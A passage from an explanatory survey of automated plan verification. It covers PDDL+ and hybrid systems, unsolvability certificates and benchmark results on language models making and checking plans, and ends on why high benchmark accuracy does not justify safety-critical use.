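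The same paper presents PDDL+, an extension of PDDL that separates what the agent does from what the world does. *Processes* change quantities continuously, as when water fills a bath. *Events* happen by themselves as soon as their conditions become true, as when the bath overflows. Scala, Percassi and Vallati (2026), in *PPS*, list traffic signals, personalised medication and unmanned aircraft among the uses of PDDL+. A plan in PDDL+ contains only the agent's actions, so the checker has to work out which events will occur. Between one planned action and the next, VAL does this as follows:

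1. It computes how each changing quantity will behave until the next action.
2. It finds the earliest time at which the conditions of an event become true, by solving for the point where a curve crosses a threshold.
3. It checks the running constraints up to that time and updates the quantities.
4. It applies the event and starts again from there, since the event may have changed the curves.
5. When no event is left in the interval, it carries out the next planned action.

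In one of Howey and colleagues' examples, a plan has to drain a tank almost completely without letting it run dry. The plan opens a valve, increases the flow and starts to reduce it at time 86. VAL finds that the tank runs dry before the flow stops. The plan works if it starts reducing the flow earlier.

Searching for events can take a lot of computation. An event's conditions may refer to any combination of objects, so an event with four parameters and 25 possible values for each has 390,625 versions. VAL therefore checks only versions that involve something that has just changed.

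#### A plan that no algorithm can check

In its general form, PDDL+ fails the last of the four conditions. Fox and Long proved this by using events to simulate a register machine. A register machine can only add one to a counter, subtract one, test for zero and jump to another instruction, but that is enough to run any program. Each instruction becomes an event whose effects trigger the event for the next instruction. The plan has a single action, which starts the machine, and the goal is that the machine has halted, so the plan is valid if and only if the program eventually halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so no algorithm can check every PDDL+ plan.

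VAL would block this particular construction because it does not let the same event occur twice at one instant, which a program with a loop would need. But this rule would not help if each instruction took a second. Fox and Long propose restricting the models. Standard numerical methods can simulate a plan efficiently if events do not set off long chains of further events and quantities follow polynomials or certain exponentials. Fox and Long argue that realistic models can usually meet these restrictions.

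Even then, the simulation is approximate. VAL computes crossing times to a limited accuracy, and Howey and colleagues acknowledge that it may put two nearly simultaneous events in the wrong order. It may also misjudge a curve that only just touches a threshold. Either error can change the rest of the simulation, so VAL is not strictly sound for these plans, even though it replays them under an explicit semantics. A checker could regain soundness by bounding its numerical errors and withholding a verdict on any plan that comes too close to a threshold.

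A bouncing ball causes a different problem. If the first bounce lasts one second and each later bounce lasts half as long as the one before, the ball bounces infinitely often within two seconds. VAL has no special handling for this case, and Howey and colleagues warn that it may fail unpredictably or never finish.

#### Time steps

Another approach is to make time discrete. *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* (2026) defines a plan as having an end time and actions that each happen at a multiple of a fixed time step δ. Validity then depends on a finite sequence of states, one for each step. PPS, a simulator for PDDL+, works this way, moving forward one step at a time and applying the processes and events. It accepts the plan if every action is possible when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. The default δ is 1.

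PPS can be exact for the discrete model, but the discrete model may differ from the continuous one. Suppose a vehicle accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² for four seconds, and a wall stands 15 metres ahead. The vehicle would travel 16 metres, so it hits the wall. A simulation that uses the speed at the start of each step gives a different answer:

| Time step | Distance after 4 seconds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
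| 1 second | 0 + 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 m | no collision |
| 0.5 seconds | 14 m | no collision |
| continuous time | 16 m | collision |

A step can also skip an event even when the computed values are correct, as when the robot arm passes a thin cable between two simulator updates. Scala and colleagues suggest running PPS with different step sizes δ to see how accurate a model is. If a smaller step changes the verdict, the larger one was too coarse. Even if the verdict stays the same, a still smaller step might change it.

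### Hybrid systems

The checks so far follow one plan, but engineers often want to know whether *any* run of a system could reach a dangerous state, for instance when the plan leaves choices to a controller or disturbances can arrive at any time. The standard model for systems that mix switching with continuous change is the *hybrid automaton*. It has a finite number of modes, such as "heater on" and "heater off", equations for how quantities change in each mode, and rules for moving between modes. Whether a hybrid automaton can reach a given state is undecidable in general, because these systems can also simulate any computer.

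Fox and Long describe several restricted classes for which the question is decidable. In a *timed automaton*, the only continuous quantities are clocks, which all run at the same speed and can be reset to zero. The clocks have infinitely many possible readings, but the rules compare them only with fixed numbers, so readings that no rule distinguishes are grouped into one region. A model checker can search all the regions because there are finitely many.

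*Initialised rectangular automata* also allow quantities to change at different rates, but each quantity must be reset whenever its rate changes. They mark the boundary of decidability, and many ordinary systems lie beyond it. If a second tap opens while a tank is filling, the water rises faster, so the model would have to set the level to some fixed value at that moment. A battery has the same problem, because its charge carries over when an instrument switches on. The lander is therefore outside the decidable classes, even if straight lines replace its curves.

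Undecidability means that no algorithm can be right about every system and always finish, but a verifier can still be sound. For example, it can calculate a range that certainly contains the water level. If the whole range is safe, the tank is safe. If part of the range is dangerous, the verifier can return "unknown", because the actual level might never enter that part.

### Unknown starting states and chance

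Sometimes a plan has to work from every initial state that might be the real one. If actions have fixed effects and their preconditions only require facts to be true, the checker can verify this with a single replay that starts from only the facts true in all of those states. Each action adds and deletes the same facts in every case, so the replay always contains exactly the facts that are true in all cases. Suppose the dispatcher does not know whether the red package is in Paris or Lille. Neither location is in the starting set, so the checker correctly rejects loading the package in Paris, which would fail if the package were in Lille.

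This shortcut no longer works when the effects of actions depend on the state, as with "load the package if it is here". With 20 packages that could each be in any of three cities, there are about 3.5 billion initial states. Checking such plans is co-NP-complete. It is in co-NP because a single initial state from which the plan fails proves the plan invalid. The proof that it is as hard as any problem in co-NP starts with a logical formula made of clauses, such as "x or not-y or z", all of which have to be true. The variables become facts with unknown initial values, and each clause gets an action that sounds an alarm if the clause is false. The plan carries out all of these actions, and the goal is that the alarm has sounded. The plan works from every initial state exactly when no assignment of true and false satisfies the whole formula. A fast checker for such plans could therefore quickly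 decide whether a formula can be satisfied, which is the classic NP-complete problem.

If outcomes depend on chance, hardly any plan is certain to work, so the specification can set a minimum probability of success instead. Suppose each of the two loading actions in the delivery plan independently succeeds 98% of the time, the driver cannot try again, and everything else always works. The plan succeeds with probability 0.98², or 96.04%, so it is valid if the minimum is 95% but not if it is 97%.

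A program can calculate a plan's probability of success exactly by tracking the probability of every state after each action. That is easy with 48 states but not with 7 × 10²¹. No general shortcut is likely to exist. If fair coin tosses set x, y and z in the alarm example, the probability of success is the proportion of assignments that do not satisfy the formula. Calculating it requires counting the satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist. Simulation takes less computation but gives only a statistical answer. If 1,000 independent simulated runs all succeed, the probability of failure is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

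### "This is the shortest plan" and "no plan exists"

Replaying a valid plan proves that the goal can be reached, but not that the plan is the shortest, since replay would also accept a plan with a pointless detour. A separate argument shows that the seven-step delivery plan is the shortest. Each of the two packages has to be loaded and unloaded, which takes four actions. The truck starts in Paris and has to visit Lille before it can bring the blue package to Lyon. The only route is Paris to Lille to Paris to Lyon, which takes three more actions. Every plan therefore needs at least seven actions, so this one is optimal.

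Bylander found that finding the shortest plan can be hard even when finding a plan is easy. If each action requires at most one fact and makes one fact true, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists. Deciding whether a plan exists with at most k actions is NP-complete, because one action may serve several goals and it is difficult to choose the best combination.

A program can prove that no plan exists by searching exhaustively and finding none. Bylander describes a search that does this with little memory. It checks whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another by trying every possible halfway state, then checking each half the same way. It stores only about log N states at a time, but it may take an enormous number of steps. If it finds no plan, it outputs only "no", so anyone who doubts the answer would have to run the search again.

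A *certificate* of unsolvability is evidence, which someone else can check, that no plan exists. One type is a set of states that contains the initial state, has no action leading out of it, and contains no state that satisfies the goal. Suppose the road between Paris and Lyon is closed. The truck can then be only in Paris or Lille, and each of the two packages only in Paris, in Lille or in the truck, which gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 states. No action leads out of this set, and the blue package is not in Lyon in any of the 18 states, so the delivery is impossible.

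With 20 packages, the same set would contain about seven billion states. A short description such as "nothing is in Lyon" would still cover them all, but not every problem has such a description. Some certificates must be exponentially long unless NP equals PSPACE, though Wang and Abdulaziz credit earlier researchers with a format whose certificates stay short for large classes of classical problems.

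#### Verified certificates for timed planning

Wang and Abdulaziz built a system that certifies unsolvability for plans with durations and whole-number quantities. It has four stages:

1. A program replaces general actions, such as "mend a fuse", with one action for each particular fuse and match.
2. An encoder translates the problem into a network of timed automata, with one automaton for each action and another for the goal.
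3. A model checker searches the network and, if it cannot reach the goal, writes a certificate.
4. A separate program checks the certificate.

The encoder and the certificate checker have computer-checked proofs of correctness in Isabelle/HOL. The model checker doesn't need one, because a mistake in its search would produce a bad certificate, which the next stage would reject. The system can therefore use a fast model checker that would be very hard to verify. The program in the first stage is still unverified, so users have to trust it, along with the PDDL parser, Isabelle's core, the compiler and the hardware.

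The central theorem is that the network can reach its goal if a valid plan exists, so if it cannot reach its goal, no valid plan exists. The converse does not hold, because the network tests numerical conditions only at the start and end of each action and may therefore allow some invalid plans. So the system can fail to certify that an unsolvable problem has no solution, but it cannot certify a solvable problem as unsolvable.

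Wang and Abdulaziz tested the system on 397 problems, with limits of 30 minutes and 48 GiB of memory. It proved 75 of them unsolvable, ran out of time on 176, ran out of memory on 135, and crashed or gave no verdict on the other 11. The best unverified tool, the model checker nuXmv, proved 146 unsolvable, and another, UPPAAL, proved 66. In the cellar, mending three fuses takes at least six seconds and one match burns for five, so a person can see that one match is not enough. No program made this calculation, so they all had to search through the possible orders, and none solved more than three of the nine cellar problems.

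### The conditions in practice

Some everyday tasks meet all four conditions almost by definition. A program can check that no neighbouring countries on a map share a colour by comparing the two colours at each border. It can check a school timetable for clashes by comparing the lessons that share a teacher or a room, and it can check a budget by adding up the costs. These plans are static arrangements, so there are no effects to simulate. Showing that a map can't be coloured with three colours, or that no cheaper timetable exists, again needs a different kind of evidence.

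The table applies the conditions to domains that researchers have studied in more detail. "Exact relative to a model" means a program can give a definite verdict, but only about a simplified description of the physical system.

| Domain | Exact check? | Deciding condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proofs | Exact | All four hold: the theorem, the proof and the rules of inference are formal, and a program checks each step | Wang and Abdulaziz |
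| Aircraft landing schedules | Exact relative to a model | Effects: the permitted landing times and the costs of delay are fixed inputs | Fox and Long |
| Oil refinery schedules | Exact relative to a model | Effects: equations stand in for the chemistry | Fox and Long |
| Robots that carry pallets | Exact relative to a model | Effects: travel times and battery use are fixed numbers | Wang and Abdulaziz |
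| Battery of a planetary lander | Partial | Decidable check: VAL finds the critical moments only approximately | Fox and Long |
| Program code under unit tests | Partial | Success: the tests cover only selected inputs | Stroebl and colleagues |
| Household tasks for robots | Partial | Effects: a program can check the order of steps, but the model may omit facts such as which way up a glass is | Grigorev and colleagues |
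| Whether a plan suits its user's style | None | Success: it has no formal definition | Kambhampati and colleagues |

Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case, because they involve nothing physical. Wang and Abdulaziz report that AI models wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines of Isabelle code that extend their system to numerical quantities. Isabelle checks each step of a proof the same way, whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

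In the refinery example, which Fox and Long take from Mark Boddy and Daniel Johnson, a real scheduling problem had about 18,000 constraints on 14,000 continuous variables, and 2,700 of the constraints were quadratic. Finding good values took a purpose-built solver, but checking proposed values only requires substituting them into the constraints. Boddy and Johnson calculated that a 1% loss of efficiency from less accurate equations could cost a refinery $250,000 a day.

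A domain's place in the table can change as people extend the model. The delivery specification leaves out the driver's hours, but Howey and colleagues use a limit on driving hours as an example of an event. When a driver reaches the maximum driving time under European law, the truck has to stop, and a valid plan must either allow for the delay or have a relief driver waiting. If the specification included a process that counts the hours and an event that stops the truck, a verifier could reject a schedule that keeps one driver at the wheel too long.

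## How accurately language models make and check plans

Classical planning has an exact check, so researchers can measure a language model's planning ability without relying on human judgment. To test whether a model can make plans, they replay each plan it writes with VAL or a similar program. To test whether it can check plans, they show it valid and invalid ones and compare its verdicts with the program's. A model may do well on one test and poorly on the other.

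### GPT-4 and the first tests

Many of these studies use Blocksworld, a domain in which a robot hand moves one block at a time to rearrange stacks on a table. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and on 200 delivery problems. They described the rules in English and translated the model's answers back into PDDL so that VAL could check them. On average, about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid.

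That average combines very different results. Given one worked example, GPT-4 solved 34% of the Blocksworld problems and 14% of the delivery problems. Valmeekam and colleagues then renamed the actions and facts in Blocksworld without changing the underlying problems. GPT-4 solved 4% when the new names were misleading words and 2% when they were random strings. Renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, because it uses only the actions' preconditions and effects. The researchers concluded that language models seemed to rely mainly on pattern matching.

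They also suggested why earlier studies had been more favourable. Planning requires knowing which actions are available and ordering them so that none undoes the conditions another needs. Language models can draw on a lot of information about actions, and a wedding plan or a recipe tests little else. Human readers also tend to forgive gaps in a plausible plan. A PDDL problem supplies the actions, so it tests only the ordering, and VAL rejects any plan with a gap.

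### o1 and impossible goals

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested it within a week on the same 600 Blocksworld problems. The best earlier model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6% of them. o1-preview solved almost all, but did much worse when the researchers changed the names or the size of the problems:

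| Blocksworld problems | Steps in the shortest plan | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 blocks, ordinary names | 2–16 | 97.8% |
| 3–5 blocks, unrelated words as names | 2–16 | 52.8% |
| 3–5 blocks, random strings as names | 2–16 | 37.3% |
| 6–20 blocks, ordinary names | 20–40 | 23.6% |

Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 small problems in a fraction of a second each. o1-preview took about 40 seconds per problem with ordinary names and cost $42 per hundred problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4.

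The same study also tested o1-preview on 100 small Blocksworld problems, each made unsolvable by adding a requirement to its goal. The model identified 27 as unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19, and wrote a full but necessarily invalid plan for the other 54. When the names in the problems were random strings, it gave full plans for 79% of the unsolvable problems. It also wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

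Replay would catch all of these invalid plans, but it could not show that the goal was impossible. Recognising that requires reasoning about every possible plan, which may be harder for language models to learn than following a single plan. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Greater model size and longer reasoning improved accuracy at judging whether an action was possible, what state it led to and whether a plan reached its goal, but neither made much difference to judging whether a state could be reached at all. The result may not apply to the leading models, which are much larger.

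### Frontier models against the best planners

By 2026, the strongest language models could compete with classical planners on far larger problems. Corrêa and colleagues wrote 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Because the tasks were new, the models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. The new Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 20 in the earlier tests.

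Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write a search program or call a planner. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The table shows how many tasks VAL confirmed as solved. Scorpion Maidu was the best of the three classical planners.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | GPT-5, random names |
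|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 21 | 31 | 12 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 38 | 40 | 33 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern on floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 10 | 18 | 3 |
| Miconic: take passengers to their floors in a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers: collect samples and send data | 31 | 16 | 14 | 15 | 10 |
| Sokoban: push boxes through a maze | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 7 |
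| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 | 38 |
| Transport: deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 30 | 27 | 34 | 21 |
| **Total (360)** | **234** | **245** | **205** | **231** | **152** |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks in total than the classical planner Scorpion Maidu, but the results varied widely by domain. Gemini did best in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats, such as making sandwiches. In the Rovers domain, Scorpion Maidu solved nearly twice as many tasks as Gemini.

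The improvement between generations is larger than any of these gaps. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205, so the scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do. Papers published later in 2026 do not necessarily test newer models. For example, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) dates from October but reports on models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

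Random names still made the tasks harder. GPT-5 solved 26% fewer of them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Recognising familiar puzzles despite the random names does not seem to explain Gemini's smaller drop. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised the puzzles in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never in the other four domains. If its success depended on recognition, it should have lost many more tasks in those other four, but it had a net loss of seven tasks in each group of four domains.

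#### Short plans and sudden failures

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks, which works but can waste steps. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, studied whether Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest plans for very large Blocksworld problems. They describe its plans as close to the theoretical minimum, but some of their figures are less impressive. In one series, with up to 220 blocks to collect from separate towers, about 58% of its plans were valid and 21% were as short as possible, so only about a third of the valid plans were optimal.

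In a harder version, each tower held two of the required blocks. The success rate stayed at about 58%, but only 10% of the problems got a shortest plan, and valid plans typically had 25–35% more steps than necessary.

In the same study, the two kinds of planner failed differently as problems grew. The classical planners stopped finding solutions beyond a certain size. Gemini went through what Bohnet and colleagues call a "zone of instability", in which it solved some very large problems and failed on others of similar size. A user could not infer from one success that Gemini would solve the next problem of that size.

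### What an unsolved task means

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to solve 115 of the 360 tasks when the tasks used ordinary names. Corrêa and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the output contained a plan that VAL accepted, so a failure could be an invalid plan, a plan in the wrong format or no plan at all. The published results do not separate these cases, and the number of invalid plans could be fewer than 115.

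The model's score of 68% is therefore the share of tasks it solved, and the share of its plans that were valid could be higher. If it gave no plan for any of the 115 tasks it failed to solve, every plan it wrote was valid. If it wrote a plan for each of them, 32% of its plans were invalid. The score is the same in both cases, but someone who carried out the plans unchecked would run into invalid ones only in the second. A classical planner that runs out of time or memory returns no plan.

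Other experiments suggest that language models tend to answer even when they should not. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the names in Blocksworld problems. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% with all of them replaced, but the model never declined to give a plan. The additional failures came from badly written actions and actions whose preconditions did not hold.

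Preconditions were also the main difficulty for GPT-4o in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. When told to reason step by step, it solved 31 of 40 solvable tasks. Only one of its nine failures was a plan that ran to the end but missed the goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a much stronger model, so it may not have failed in the same way.

Failing a task also does not show that a model cannot solve it, because each model had only one attempt and might have succeeded on another. Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of the Blocksworld tasks with random names, eight more than its successor.

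### GPT-4 as a checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could recognise valid plans. For each of 100 Blocksworld problems, they prepared five plans: a correct one, one with an impossible action, one that missed the goal, a random one and one GPT-4 had written. They ran a similar test on graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour.

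| Task | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 18.55% (64 of 345 invalid plans) | 15.48% (24 of 155 valid plans) |
| Blocksworld with changed names | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 97.1% (100 of 103) |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% (25 of 382 invalid colourings) | 95.8% (113 of 118 valid colourings) |

The paper's figures for ordinary Blocksworld are not entirely consistent. Its breakdown by type of plan adds up to 49 false acceptances, which would be a rate of 14.2%.

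When GPT-4 checked graph colourings, it rejected nearly all of them. It typically claimed, wrongly, that two points of the same colour were connected. Its verdicts were 72.4% accurate, but rejecting every colouring would have been 76.4% accurate.

In Blocksworld, GPT-4 correctly rejected all 100 random plans but accepted 30 of the 100 plans that the researchers had built to contain an impossible action. It also accepted 15 of 40 plans with an impossible action that it had written itself. The random plans therefore made the checker look better than it would be in use, since a planner's mistakes are usually less obvious.

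#### When a model checks its own plans

A checker's errors matter even more when a model keeps writing plans until the checker accepts one. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write a plan, check it and try again if it found a fault, up to 15 times. Of the 100 final plans, 45 were invalid, and GPT-4 had accepted 38 of those.

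That is a false acceptance rate of 84%, far above the 18.55% in the later test, although the model and the domain were the same. The main reason is probably that the process stopped as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan, so most of the invalid plans left at the end were ones it had failed to catch. For a user, it is more useful to know that 41% of the 92 final plans GPT-4 accepted were invalid.

This process still raised the success rate in Blocksworld from 40% to 55%, partly because it gave GPT-4 more attempts. In graph colouring, Stechly and colleagues found that the success rate fell from 16% to 2% because GPT-4 replaced correct answers with worse ones. Replacing GPT-4's own checks with a sound verifier gave better results in every domain they tried.

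### Checking one action at a time

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind later got much better results from the same basic idea in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write, check and revise its plans for 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The share of valid plans rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. VAL scored the final plans but gave the model no feedback.

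The two teams asked for the check in different ways. The standard Blocksworld prompt from Stechly and colleagues gave the rules in English and told GPT-4 to say whether the plan was valid, then explain any fault. GPT-4 therefore gave its verdict before any working. The DeepMind prompt included the PDDL domain and told the model to do the following for each action:

1. Find the action's preconditions in the domain definition.
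2. Check whether they hold.
3. Apply the action and write out the resulting state.

The model gave a verdict only after that. These instructions describe the replay procedure in words. Writing out each state lets the model look up the current facts when it reaches the next action, instead of working them out again from the beginning.

The procedure had other advantages. The model saw 16 solved problems before it planned, whereas GPT-4 had seen one. It could revise a plan up to ten times, with its failed plans and critiques still in the prompt. In the best version, it also saw eight worked examples of checking and checked each plan five times, taking the majority verdict. With a single check per plan, the success rate was 85.5%.

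Bohnet and colleagues then removed these elements one after another, using 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. Each row of the table keeps the removals above it:

| Version of the check | Valid first plans | Valid final plans |
|---|---|---|
| Full version, with five votes | 57.1% | 84.6% |
| Without voting | 56.2% | 79.7% |
| Without worked examples of checking | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Without the domain definition | 56.0% | 74.4% |
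| Without the three-step instructions | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Without the instruction to verify each action | 56.1% | 57.5% |

The last version still asked the model to reason step by step about the plan as a whole, but the gain almost disappeared. When Stechly and colleagues told GPT-4 to reason before giving its verdict in Blocksworld, its false acceptance rate fell to 7.6%, but its false rejection rate rose to 23.9%, and the success rate of the whole process fell slightly to 53%. Neither study found much benefit from a general request to reason, so the two conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

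The studies used different models as well as different prompts, so the prompt does not fully explain the difference in their results. With the DeepMind method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld.

The most common error was still accepting invalid plans. On the problems with three to seven blocks, the method without voting or worked examples of checking had a success rate of 79.5%, compared with 92.7% for the same process with VAL as the checker. Using VAL did not always help, however. In Blocksworld with changed names, the full method raised the success rate from 22.3% to 37.8%, and the process with VAL reached 37.3%. The model rarely wrote a valid plan for these problems, so there was seldom one for any checker to accept.

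A model's activations may contain more information about whether an answer is correct than its stated verdict does. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge answers to planning questions from the activations of the small models in their study. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own verdicts.

### Can language models plan?

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which ran the GPT-4 and o1 tests, argued for years that language models cannot plan. It said that models before o1 worked by approximate retrieval, producing text that resembled their training data. This would explain why changing the names hurt their performance so much. It would also mean that checking a plan need not be easier for these models than making one, because they would be neither replaying the plan nor searching for one, even though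 replay takes less computation than search.

The account fitted GPT-4 well, and the group described o1 as a new kind of model that approximates reasoning. Later results are strong evidence against the broader claim that language models cannot plan or check plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 difficult tasks in which every name was a random string. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a conventional model, could correct many of its own plans when given instructions to replay them. The older view still appears in recent papers. In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues cited a finding that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard PDDL problems, but results from Corrêa and colleagues have superseded that figure.

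Kambhampati's group also argued that a language model's output is not guaranteed to be correct, and better scores have not changed that. A high success rate measures performance only on the problems tested, and o1-preview's fell from 97.8% to 23.6% on larger problems. Nothing known about Gemini 3.1 Pro guarantees that its next plan will be valid, even for a task much like those it has solved. Corrêa and colleagues, who think the question of whether language models can plan is nearly settled, agree that planning with a language model is neither sound nor complete.

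## Why high accuracy is not enough for safety-critical use

A system without a guarantee can still be good enough to use. Nobody proves a truck driver's judgement correct before issuing a licence. The lack of soundness therefore doesn't settle whether language models should make or check plans in *safety-critical* uses, where a failure can kill, injure or cause serious irreversible damage. The argument against relying on accuracy there has four premises and a conclusion:

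1. Safety-critical use needs grounds to believe that serious failures are rarer than a stated bound.
2. Benchmark accuracy is an average that counts all errors alike.
3. A feasible test cannot establish very low failure rates.
4. Conditions in use differ from conditions in the test.
5. So accuracy alone does not support safety-critical use.

The argument is about evidence, so it could apply even to a checker that in fact fails only once in a billion plans. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, distinguishes the reliability a system achieves from the reliability anyone can demonstrate before it enters service. Some civil aircraft have had excellent safety records, but nobody could have measured those records before they flew.

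### How rare serious failures must be

Aviation has some of the most explicit targets. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US aviation regulator's guidance on systems in large aircraft, ties the permitted frequency of a failure to its severity:

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
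| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Even that rate is not enough by itself, because with narrow exceptions the FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. If one wrong verdict from a plan checker could bring down an aircraft, a low error rate would not make the design acceptable.

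Other industries accept much higher failure rates. Littlewood gives the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where software helps to shut down the reactor in an emergency. The original target was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Experts judged that the evidence supported only one in 1,000, and a review of the whole plant's safety found that this was sufficient. Safety-critical use therefore needs a stated bound in both industries, but the size of the bound varies enormously.

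The case that a system meets its bound can rest on non-statistical evidence. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance", planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. Littlewood objects that good practice is necessary, but no evidence shows it is sufficient for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

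Nobody has measured a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ for new flight software, so the lack of such a measurement is not by itself a fair reason to reject a language model. But users of a language model depend more heavily on test results, because its behaviour comes from training and engineers can't trace it back to requirements line by line, as they can with a conventional program.

### What an average hides

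Accuracy counts a plan that delivers a parcel late the same as a plan that injures someone. The aviation table, by contrast, allows minor failures to be about a million times as frequent as catastrophic ones. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a system fails on the same problems every time or on different ones.

*EarthRecord* provides an example. In *EarthRecord* (2026), AI models answered 226 questions about changes in land over four decades of satellite images. Each model answered every question three times. The last column is the average accuracy that follows from the other figures:

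| Model | Always right | Right once or twice | Never right | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 | 88.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 174 | 18 | 34 | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 164 | 36 | 26 | 80.8% |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Flash have almost the same average score, but Gemini was inconsistent on twice as many questions. Repeating a question could expose some of Gemini's errors, because its answers would disagree. Repetition would have been less useful with GPT-6 Astra, which was wrong all three times on 34 questions.

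A single run can also hide a large difference between models. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that the margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol overlapped after one run on 25 problems. Over three runs, Astra solved all 25 problems every time, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the consistency of 18 models with a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

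Each of the five models succeeded on every family of problems when it needed only one success in four tries, so the models could solve the problems but didn't do so every time. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so a robot that plans from camera images would face more risk than the overall accuracy suggests. However, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so the error rates are probably higher than on ordinary questions of the same kind.

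#### Wrong answers in the answer key

Measured accuracy also depends on whether the benchmark's own answers are correct. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* and suggested that around 30% of the official answers could be wrong. The benchmark's developers partially replicated the finding and said they hoped to begin revising the benchmark continuously.

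Even a failure rate of one in 1,000 tasks would matter for safety, but no score on a benchmark can show that a system fails less often than that if 1% of its answers are wrong. A perfect system would score 99%, and a system could score 100% only by reproducing every mistake in the answer key. Planning benchmarks largely avoid this problem when VAL can check the plans, but many practical tasks have no exact verifier.

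### From one plan to many

Benchmarks usually report the success rate for one plan, but an organisation may use a planner thousands of times. If each plan independently has a 99% chance of working, the probability that 100 plans all work is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 99% chance that all 100 work, the failure rate per plan would have to be about one in 10,000.

Failures may not be independent. A road closure missing from the specification could make every plan for that day fail. If each plan has a 99% chance of success, the chance that 100 plans all succeed is 37% when failures are independent and higher when they cluster. The expected number of failures in 100 plans is still one, but with clustering, more plans fail on a bad day.

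A checker can remove many of the failures, but its accuracy is not the probability that an accepted plan is valid. Let b be the share of proposed plans that are valid, α the false acceptance rate and β the false rejection rate. The share of accepted plans that are invalid is:

(1 − b)α / [(1 − b)α + b(1 − β)]

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 1% of invalid plans and wrongly rejects 1% of valid ones, so it is 99% accurate whatever the planner proposes. Out of 10,000 proposals, it would accept:

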